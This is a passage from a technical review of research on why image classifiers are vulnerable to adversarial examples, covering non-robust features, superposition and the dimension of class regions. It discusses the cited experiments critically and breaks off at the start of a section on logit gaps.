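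The reply deals with the main result but not every use of the method. Wallace tested on the same 32 points that the first network had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested on new photographs, where memorising accidental patterns would not help. Good accuracy after retraining is evidence of a useful feature only when the test uses new data.

Robust features may also leak information about the assigned label. With random targets, an image's visible content is at first unrelated to its label, but the attack may make a dog very slightly more cat-like in ways a robust network would also use. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a linear classifier on ten features that Goh could prove were robust. With random targets, it reached 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 63.3 per cent in the original experiment. Goh gives the comparison figure as 88 per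 cent, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result instead. With the next class as the label, Goh's classifier reached only 6.8 per cent, which is below chance. The original experiment's 43.7 per cent with next-class labels is therefore the stronger evidence for non-robust features, and Goh thinks it plausible that they account for most of that accuracy.

### What counts as a feature

Nakkiran considers the formal definition empty, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real data. Goh shows how to make one. For example, the strong input from the toy distribution, which has a usefulness of 0.9, can be added to 20 times an irrelevant pixel with a standard deviation of 0.01. Rescaled to unit variance, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.88. By his formula, an $L_2$ change of 0.1 lowers this to −1.08. The mixture therefore counts as a useful,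 non-robust feature, although its usefulness comes entirely from a robust input and the added pixel only makes it fragile.

The authors accept the criticism of their definition but argue that their experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation. An attack on this feature would change only the irrelevant pixel, so a network trained on the relabelled images would connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail on the test set. The networks in the experiment did well on that test set.

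They also say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, as they noted in a footnote to the original paper. If some do, removing every bug would still leave a network vulnerable. Despite the paper's title, they therefore think that bugs and features can both cause adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, says that even the sceptics in the exchange failed to refute the empirical argument and ended up extending it. That is a fair description for the relabelling experiment, which Nakkiran replicated with ordinary attacks. But the discussion did not settle how much of the vulnerability of ordinary networks comes from useful features and how much from bugs.

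### Separating bugs from features in 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure the two shares. They assume that networks trained in the same way from different random starts learn the same useful patterns but have different bugs. They trained four such copies of the attacked network, averaged their outputs, and compared this average for the original image $x$ and the adversarial one $x'$:

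$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{D_{y,t}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of confidences are identical. $D_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the outputs for an ordinary image of the original class and one of the target class. A score of 1 means the four copies' outputs for the original dog and the altered dog differ as much as their outputs for a real dog and a real cat do on average. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

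They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of a targeted cross-entropy attack and scored only the successful attempts. The last two columns are for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| $L_\infty$ budget | Undefended: robust accuracy | Undefended: successes scoring below 0.10 | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: successes scoring below 0.10 |
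|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the undefended network also affected the copies. At 1/255, nearly two-thirds of the successful attacks counted as bugs under this cut-off. A stricter cut-off of 0.01 lowers that share to 23 per cent, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range rather than two separate kinds.

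Bugs may still be important despite the figure for 8/255. The targeted cross-entropy keeps rewarding higher confidence after the label has changed, so an attack with budget to spare will probably keep adding patterns of the target class even if a bug was already enough. Results at smaller budgets are more useful for explaining why tiny changes suffice. At 3/255 the undefended network already fails on almost every image, and about 40 per cent of those failures are bugs by the looser cut-off. Useful features account for much of this network's vulnerability, but probably not all of it.

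The measure assumes that the copies share features but not bugs. However, four networks with the same architecture and training data could share a bug, which would then count as a feature, or miss a useful pattern that only the attacked network had learned. Crawford and colleagues support the assumption by repeating Nakkiran's construction. Training on relabelled images from ordinary attacks gave 62.0 per cent accuracy with random targets and 33.4 per cent with the next class as the target. With perturbations designed not to affect the copies, accuracy fell to 11.3 and 7.8 per cent respectively.

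They also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to finished adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept the target label 95 per cent of the time. Those designed not to affect the copies kept it only 4 per cent of the time and went back to the original label 86 per cent of the time. Such bugs seem to occupy small, sharply bounded regions, and Crawford and colleagues' plots of the loss surface around the examples showed the same shape.

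SAM reduced the share of bugs at small budgets but didn't make the useful features harder to change. The average $L_\infty$ change needed to alter them was 0.013 with or without SAM, and 0.051 after adversarial training. A method can therefore remove many of the bugs and still leave the network with almost no robust accuracy at 5/255.

Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the images rebuilt with a robust network and found that a network trained on them had only 2.0 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network. The new network had apparently learned fragile features again, rather than just being left unprotected against bugs, since only 9.6 per cent of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. When the team used this network as the filter for another round of rebuilding, the resulting images looked like those from an undefended network.

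The rebuilt dataset evidently still contained fragile patterns, although Ilyas and colleagues had intended the filtering to leave only robust ones. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset's features depend both on the dataset and on how a network processes the images. That supports Nakkiran's complaint that the definition depends on which classifiers one considers.

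## Experiments on features that share directions inside the network

Whether a small change can exploit a pattern may also depend on how the network stores it. A layer with 512 units outputs 512 numbers, called its activations. A network that recognises a thousand kinds of object probably has to represent more than 512 properties of an image, such as fur, wheels or floppy ears. It can if the properties share units, which researchers call superposition. Some researchers suspect this sharing is the main reason small changes fool networks.

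In this work, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activation space. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

### Three features in a plane

If a layer has only two units, its activations are points in a plane. Two features fit at right angles without affecting each other. Three features fit if they are 120 degrees apart:

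$$v_1=(1,\ 0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the activations are $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. The next layer reads feature $j$ by taking the dot product with its direction:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Any two of the three directions have a dot product of −1/2, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the other two readouts by 1/2 each.

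When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readouts are (1, −0.5, −0.5), which a ReLU turns into the correct values, (1, 0, 0). When features 1 and 2 are both present, each at strength 1, the readouts are (0.5, 0.5, −1), so both features come out at half strength. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary data almost never contain. Suppose a feature overlaps with 1,000 others, each with a dot product of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each of the others by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its overlap, moves the feature's readout by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. Adding the feature itself at full strength would move the readout just as much, but the $L_2$ size of this change is only 0.32. This is Goodfellow's argument about many small effects, applied to features instead of pixels.

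If $n$ features of length 1 spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, one feature's squared dot products with all $n$ features, including itself, add up to $n/m$. An attack that changes the feature strengths by at most $\epsilon$ in $L_2$ norm can therefore move that feature's readout by up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n/m}$. This is $1.22\epsilon$ for three features in a plane and $3.16\epsilon$ for ten features per dimension.

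The output layer reads classes in the same way, with logit $w_c\cdot h$ for class $c$. Three classes whose directions are 120 degrees apart still cause no errors, because each logit is 1.5 times the evidence for its class minus half the total evidence. The total is the same for all three, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest logit.

Adding a fourth class can change that. For example, cat can be at (1, 0), dog at (0, 1), truck at (−1, 0) and ship at (0, −1). An image with 0.5 units of evidence for cat and 0.45 for dog has logits of 0.5 and 0.45 for those classes. Adding 0.1 units of evidence for truck lowers the cat logit to 0.4. The network then classifies the image as a dog, even though the evidence for cat is still the strongest and the evidence for dog hasn't changed.

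### The 2022 toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements without any instruction to do so. Their networks compress $n$ features into $m$ numbers and try to rebuild them:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Each feature is zero with a set probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error. When features were rarely zero, the networks stored the $m$ most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As sparsity increased, the networks stored more features, first in antipodal pairs (two features in opposite directions) and then in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Storing the extra features is worthwhile because the ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is present.

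A stored feature has a direction of length close to 1, so the sum of the squared weights roughly counts the stored features. Dividing this sum by $m$ gives the number of features per dimension.

Without superposition, the combined weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition they are closer to (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, and an attacker can use every non-zero entry. Elhage and colleagues allowed $L_2$ changes of up to 10 per cent of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. This pattern follows from the formula above if vulnerability means squared error, because the square of $\epsilon\sqrt{n/m}$ is proportional to $n/m$.

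More data would not remove this weakness, because superposition is the best way to represent sparse features even with unlimited data. Adversarial training reduced superposition in a brief trial, but eliminating it required training against attacks as large as 80 per cent of the input's length. The team hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Gorton and Lewis's interventions

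Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments. Their toy networks compress 100 equally important features into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks and varied only how often each feature was present, from always to 10 per cent of the time. They measured superposition as features per dimension. (Their printed formula seems to divide by the number of features rather than the number of hidden units, which must be a slip, since they treat values above 1 as proof of superposition.)

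To measure robustness, they added a little noise to each input and took one gradient step that raised the reconstruction error, with an $L_2$ limit of 10 per cent of the average input's length. They compared each network's vulnerability with that of a network without superposition. These networks don't classify anything, so "vulnerable" here means the reconstruction gets worse.

Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. The correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99 with the 2022 attack, which targets one output feature at a time.

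Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could affect robustness in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because fewer ReLUs are active when fewer features are present, which leaves an attack fewer routes to the output. They also ran the intervention in the other direction by training new networks for 150,000 steps on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, using the same range of sparsities. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust network.

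This shows that training for robustness reduces superposition in these toy networks, but the reduction may not account for all of the added robustness. The networks trained this way were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, and Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others. The dip at antipodal pairs also suggests that the number of features alone is not enough to predict vulnerability.

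### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder performs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They expect it to do worse when there is more superposition, because it has more features to find and tell apart. They trained these autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained with different budgets. The layer widths they report, from 256 to 2,048, don't fit ResNet18, whose last layer before the logits has 512 values, so some detail of the set-up is wrong as printed.

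Using the same number of directions, the autoencoder reconstructed activations better for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network ignores much of the fine detail in an image, which may make its activations easier to describe. If it has dropped fragile patterns, it also has fewer features to store. The change that made the network robust would then also have reduced superposition, and the reduction would not be the cause of the robustness.

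They also counted how many dictionary directions were active in 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after a many-step attack. In the first layer, the averages were 36, 46 and 40. Interference would produce such increases, since an attacker has to activate many features slightly. But attacked images differ from the images the autoencoder trained on, and it might need more directions to describe any unfamiliar activations. It is also unclear why the one-step attack barely changed the average in the last stage, since one step is usually enough to fool an undefended network.

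Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't vary superposition directly in a real network. Their ResNet18 results therefore show that adversarial training changes a measure related to superposition. The results don't prove that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust, or show how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. The paper's title is much stronger than this evidence justifies.

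### Predicting an attack from the arrangement of classes

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains several numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input into $m$ hidden values, $h=W_e x$, and computes the logits of $k$ classes from them. After any change to the input, the team could add up the numbers again to see whether the correct class had changed too, and so whether the attack had caused a real error.

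To raise the logit of class $t$ relative to class $s$ as much as possible within an $L_2$ budget, an attacker should choose

$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

The attack therefore changes input $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, where $v_i$ is the input's direction among the hidden values. Suppose class 1 is at (1, 0) and class 2 is at (0, 1). If class 3 is halfway between them, at $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the inputs for class 3, because the dot product is 0. If class 3 is at $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the dot product is $-\sqrt2$, and the attack strongly lowers those inputs. Both cases have the same number of classes and dimensions, so the attack depends on how the directions are arranged, not just on how crowded the layer is.

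The team compared this prediction with the input changes found by projected gradient descent. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of 0. In a linear network, an attack that follows gradients should roughly agree with the formula whether or not there is superposition, because the formula is the input gradient of the difference between two logits.

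The comparison with uncrowded networks is more informative. When $m=k$, the networks stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempts changed the prediction without also changing the correct answer. The next table gives robust accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 0.2 for networks with two and five hidden dimensions.

| Hidden dimensions | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
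|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100 per cent, probably because this measure also counts ordinary errors and changes that alter the correct answer. Adding classes makes the task harder and the layer more crowded, but class count alone can't explain the pattern, because eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1 per cent while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2 per cent.

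Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. However, superposition is sufficient only in some arrangements. Three classes arranged in a triangle, 120 degrees apart, meet their definition of superposition but never cause an error.

The arrangement also determines which other networks an attack fools. Rotating all the directions in a network together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. The team trained networks from different random starts on data with three patterns of correlation. When classes were uncorrelated, the networks arranged them differently and 5 per cent of attacks carried over. When classes came in correlated pairs, 33 per cent carried over. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly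 the same arrangement and 98 per cent carried over.

### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on four sets of photographs, without adversarial training. Each model had a narrow layer of $m$ values just before the logits. For each successful attack, they used the input gradients to calculate how much the change in the pixels pushed each logit, and compared this with the overlaps $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$ from the output layer. They left out the original class and the target, which would match automatically. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as the overlaps predicted.

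The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255. "Overlap" is the average absolute cosine between two class directions.

| Width of the narrow layer | Overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual push | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
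| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell with width in a ResNet-50 (from 0.80 to 0.33) and in an MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without convolutions or attention (from 0.70 to 0.15). So overlaps help predict which other classes an attack affects, but part of this correlation follows from the design. All ten logits are linear functions of the narrow layer, so if that layer has only two values, any change to it moves the logits in a heavily restricted pattern. The attack must also move the activations towards the target, which makes a match with $w_t-w_s$ likely.

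The last column is evidence against superposition among the classes being the main cause of these networks' vulnerability. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 cut the overlap by four fifths but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points, whereas giving each class its own dimension in the toy classifier removed adversarial examples altogether. Stevinson and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same table. In their tests, accuracy under blur, noise and other common corruptions fell along with ordinary accuracy as the layer narrowed. Since accuracy under attack hardly varied, they argue that vulnerability isn't a general effect of reduced capacity. That is reasonable, but nothing in the figures suggests that the narrow layer caused the vulnerability either. Superposition in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't measure, might still be responsible.

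They also trained vision transformers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently make networks vulnerable. For this experiment they report correlations but not robust accuracies, so the results are evidence that the structure of attacks changed, but not that attacks succeeded more often.

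For earlier layers, the team ran a preliminary test of sparse autoencoders on a large pretrained vision transformer. Replacing the activations of attacked images with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised accuracy from 0 to only 1 or 2 per cent in three of the four layers tested, and to 11 per cent in the last. The reconstructions therefore preserve most of what makes the attack work, which gives some support to Gorton and Lewis's use of such autoencoders on attacked images.

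### Superposition and non-robust features

Gorton and Lewis's title is a reply to that of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute many adversarial examples to fragile but useful patterns in the data. Both accounts predict that adversarial examples will carry over between networks trained on similar data, and that robust networks will be easier for people to interpret. Both also predict that robust networks will lose some ordinary accuracy, because they have to give up either the fragile patterns, in Ilyas and colleagues' account, or the extra features that superposition lets a network store, in Gorton and Lewis's.

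The non-robust-feature account can also explain the correlation in the 2022 toy models. Participants in an online discussion of that work pointed out that a network that has to learn more features also gives an attacker more features to use.

Both accounts can accommodate the relabelling experiment, in which networks trained on adversarial images with the wrong labels learned to classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the adversarial changes encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". For a new network to learn to classify ordinary photographs, the changes must also contain something that real members of the target class share. In the four-class example, an attacker gets a cat classified as a dog by adding evidence for truck. A new network trained on many such images, labelled "dog", would tend to associate signs of a truck with dogs, which wouldn't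 help it recognise ordinary dogs. Gradient attacks usually add what real dogs share as well, because the formula for the best attack also raises the target's own inputs.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about a network with enough room to store every feature without overlap. If the data contain a fragile pattern that predicts the label, such a network would still use it, and an attacker could still reverse it. In the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, even the best possible classifier fails, so rearranging its features can't help. If overlap is the problem, the network would become more robust without giving up any feature. On this view, as Stevinson and colleagues explain, the same feature can be robust when stored at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and brittle when it overlaps with them.

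An experiment to separate the two causes would need networks that use the same features of the same data but store them with different amounts of overlap. Researchers would then compare the smallest changes that fool each network. Stevinson's toy classifier comes close, but it had no faint, easily reversed patterns to learn, so it can't be used to measure how much each cause contributes when both are present. In a real network, researchers can't list all the features or set how much they overlap. A wider network may store more features, so changing the width isn't a substitute for setting the overlap.

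Crawford and colleagues' measure for counting bugs doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. If the similarly trained copies arrange their features alike, an attack that works only through overlap would affect them too, and would then count as a useful feature.

### The argument from width and depth

A critic in the same online discussion argued that if narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, then deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. The critic cited 2022 experiments by Huang and colleagues that found the opposite.

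Another participant replied that this prediction doesn't follow from the superposition account, because two networks with the same features and the same number of units should have similar amounts of superposition. The critic answered that if a thin layer and a wide one have to represent the same amount of information about an image, the thin layer must hold more per unit.

The disagreement depends on whether every layer has to store every feature. With 1,000 features and 500 units, a single layer stores two features per unit. Two layers of 250 units also store two per unit if each holds a different half of the features, but four per unit if each has to hold all of them. The discussion included no measurement of which case is closer to the networks that Huang's group compared. Depth also changes how a network computes its features, so its effect on robustness may not come from superposition.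 The objection shows that the number of units in a layer is a poor predictor of robustness, but testing the superposition account would require measuring how much features overlap in those networks.

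## Measurements of trained networks and of human observers

The overlap between features inside a large network is hard to measure, but anyone with access to the network can measure its outputs. Researchers have used these outputs to estimate how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. If the region labelled "cat" reaches nearly every part of that space, every photograph is close to an image that the network labels "cat".

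### Confident labels for random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in 2014 by giving their classifiers pure noise. They drew every value in each image independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a confidence above 0.5. They used 10,000 noise images for the digit classifiers and 1,000 for the CIFAR-10 network.

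| Classifier | Noise images given a class | Mean confidence on those images |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output (MNIST) | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate yes-or-no output per digit (MNIST) | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layer (MNIST) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network (MNIST) | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network (CIFAR-10) | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A network with a softmax output has no option for "none of these", although it could assign equal confidence to every class. The network in the second row could give every digit a low score, but it still detected a digit in two thirds of the noise images. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to linear scores becoming more extreme further from the training data. This noise is very far from that data because about half of its values are negative, and pixel values can't be negative.

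The labels were also very uneven. The maxout network labelled 45.3 per cent of the noise inputs it mistook for digits as a 5 and none as an 8, and the CIFAR-10 network never labelled noise as an airplane, car, horse, ship or truck. The noise test therefore doesn't show that every class has a large region. A second test comes closer to showing this. One gradient step towards a chosen class made the network assign noise to that class 75.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The step always worked for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7 per cent of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. Training a maxout network on noise removed all its errors on noise, but noise altered by a single gradient step still fooled it.

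### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study the question in modern networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all valid images that the network assigns to the class with a confidence above 0.9, and compare its dimension with that of the set of real photographs of the class.

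To sample from a class region, they start with an image of random values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They take gradient steps that raise the logarithm of the network's confidence in the class, clip the values to the valid range after each step, and stop once the confidence passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times per class and estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

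The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the cloud along its principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If a cloud has a variance of 1 in each of three directions, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is along one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbours estimate of dimension uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that the second-nearest is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the nearest is $\mu^{-d}$. The second-nearest is more than twice as far away a quarter of the time in two dimensions, but about once in a million cases in 20 dimensions. The estimate is the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios of the two distances. It is too low unless the number of samples grows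 exponentially with the dimension, so for the networks it is only a lower bound.

| Network and class | Values per image | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, class region | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, class region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
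| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, full-size images, LSUN scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |

The undefended WideResNet classifies 94.78 per cent of ordinary test images correctly and none under attack at 8/255. Because the volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently classifies as cats exponentially many images that no person would. They propose that adversarial examples arise because the cat region fills so much of the space that every image of a dog is close to it.

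CLIP has no fixed list of classes and instead scores how well an image matches a text. Natural images reach about 0.3 for a simple prompt such as "an image of a cat", and noise reaches about 0.25. The team set the threshold at 0.6, twice the score of an ordinary photograph, so CLIP's "cat" region in this experiment also leaves out typical photographs of cats. As a control, the team included a meaningless string of letters. Its region had the same dimension as the regions for real scenes, so the measured dimension doesn't depend on whether the text means anything. The samples for both looked like noise.

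### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with vulnerability. They replace the class region with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point of the $D$-dimensional cube of images. The expected squared distance from another random point to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term comes from the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. In each of them, the point and the centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains in the other directions if the point lies outside the ellipsoid.

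For a 20-dimensional ellipsoid in the space of CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance is about 509, only slightly less than the 512 between two random points. It falls almost linearly as the dimension grows. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the paper reports a squared distance of about 50 (a distance of about 7), but the formula gives about 11 (a distance of about 3.3) for the half-axes the paper used, which range from 6 to 30. The model reproduces the trend but doesn't explain why a budget of 8/255 per value is enough, since changing every value by that amount moves the image an $L_2$ distance of only 1.74.

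### Whether starting from noise inflates the dimension

If a network's confidence in a class varies continuously with the image, confidence above 90 per cent stays above 90 per cent after a small enough change to the image in any direction. Every non-empty class region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even in robust networks. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the sampler started.

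Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction, so a million samples of it, with no network involved, would give a participation ratio of about $D/(1+D/10^6)$, or 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report almost exactly these values for their undefended networks. The networks' samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of noise. This is probably because a slight change to the noise is enough for an undefended network to reach 90 per cent confidence, so the sampler stops with the noise nearly intact.

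A sampler that started from photographs of dogs would presumably give a very different dimension for the same cat region. It would stop at dogs with faint changes, which vary in much the same few directions as the original photographs. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the sampling from photographs and found slightly shorter distances to the class region than from noise, but they report no dimension for those samples.

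An older method avoids this problem. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) starts from a training image of another class and allows changes only along $d$ randomly chosen directions. In three-dimensional space, a plane and a line usually meet because their dimensions add up to three, whereas two lines usually miss. CIFAR-10 images have 3072 dimensions, so by the same reasoning, if the search needs $d$ directions to reach the target class reliably, the class region has about $3072-d$ dimensions. For an undefended ResNet on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 directions were enough to reach 50 per cent confidence in any of the ten classes, which puts every class region above 3,000 dimensions. The kind of starting image made no difference.

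The noisy start therefore does not fully explain the high dimension. But the method does not limit how far the search may go, so it measures how easily an attacker can reach a class, not how close the class is. In a nearly linear network, an attacker confined to 72 random directions out of 3,072 needs a change about $\sqrt{3072/72}$, or 6.5, times as long as one who can use them all. When the shortest change is tiny, a change 6.5 times as long is still small, so large input gradients alone would produce this result.

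The dimension of the photographs is also uncertain. Fort and colleagues put the participation ratio of a CIFAR-10 class at about 260, while the 2026 paper gives about 10 for what should be the same quantity. Both figures are far below 3,000, so the contrast with undefended networks holds, but the discrepancy is more serious for robust networks.

### Dimension and robustness across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have class regions of lower dimension. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. The participation ratio, averaged over classes, fell as robust accuracy rose, from about 3,060 for the undefended network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from random noise to the class region rose from near zero to about 600. They found the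 same trends in a smaller set of ImageNet networks.

The participation ratio varies widely between the classes of a single network. In one network with a robust accuracy of 43.21 per cent, it was 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become considerably more robust while the measured dimension of some class regions remains nearly full. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07 per cent, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. For those three classes, the sampler turned noise into pictures that a person can recognise.

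Salvatore and colleagues say that even the most robust networks remain badly misaligned with human perception, because the networks' dimension of 250 is far more than 10. But the 2022 estimate for photographs is 260, and by that estimate those networks would have roughly reached the dimension of real images. The networks' samples mostly still look like noise, which is better evidence of misalignment than the comparison of dimensions.

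The correlation is also only weak evidence that high dimension causes vulnerability. None of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional class regions. Adversarial training shrinks the input gradients, which makes a network harder to fool and also makes the sampler move further and reshape the noise more. The smaller gradients could explain both changes without either causing the other.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 adds to the problem. Undefended networks often give ordinary test images a confidence of 0.95 or more, whereas robust networks give images they classify correctly only 0.6 to 0.7. For a robust network, the sampler is therefore searching for images that get higher confidence than most real photographs. A class region can also shrink without the network becoming more robust. Halving all the logits of the cat photograph, from (4, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 0.5), lowers the confidence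 in "cat" from 0.84 to 0.63. Halving a network's logits for every image shrinks every region above 0.9 but doesn't change any prediction or the size of any smallest adversarial change.

Results from other networks count against a general rule that lower dimension means more robustness. Fort and colleagues trained WideResNets of 11 sizes, 15 times each, and found that those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise, blur and other common corruptions. They also found that averaging the outputs of several networks lowers the dimension, yet Goodfellow's average of twelve networks was still easy to fool. These studies used different measures and networks, so they don't refute the 2026 correlation.

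A causal test would be to train a network to have class regions of lower dimension, without showing it any attacked images, and then attack it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a similar test by training networks to have smaller input gradients, and recovered most of the benefit of adversarial training. Nobody seems to have tested dimension this way, although Salvatore and colleagues suggest that other training methods could reduce it.

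### Near ties between the two highest logits

The size of a class region says little about how close a particular photograph is to a decision boundary. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, approached this through the gap between the two highest logits. They first measured how the error rate grows with very small budgets. They define adversarial error as the accuracy on ordinary images minus the accuracy under attack, and found that it follows a power law:

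$$\text{adversarial error}\approx A\,\epsilon^{B}$$

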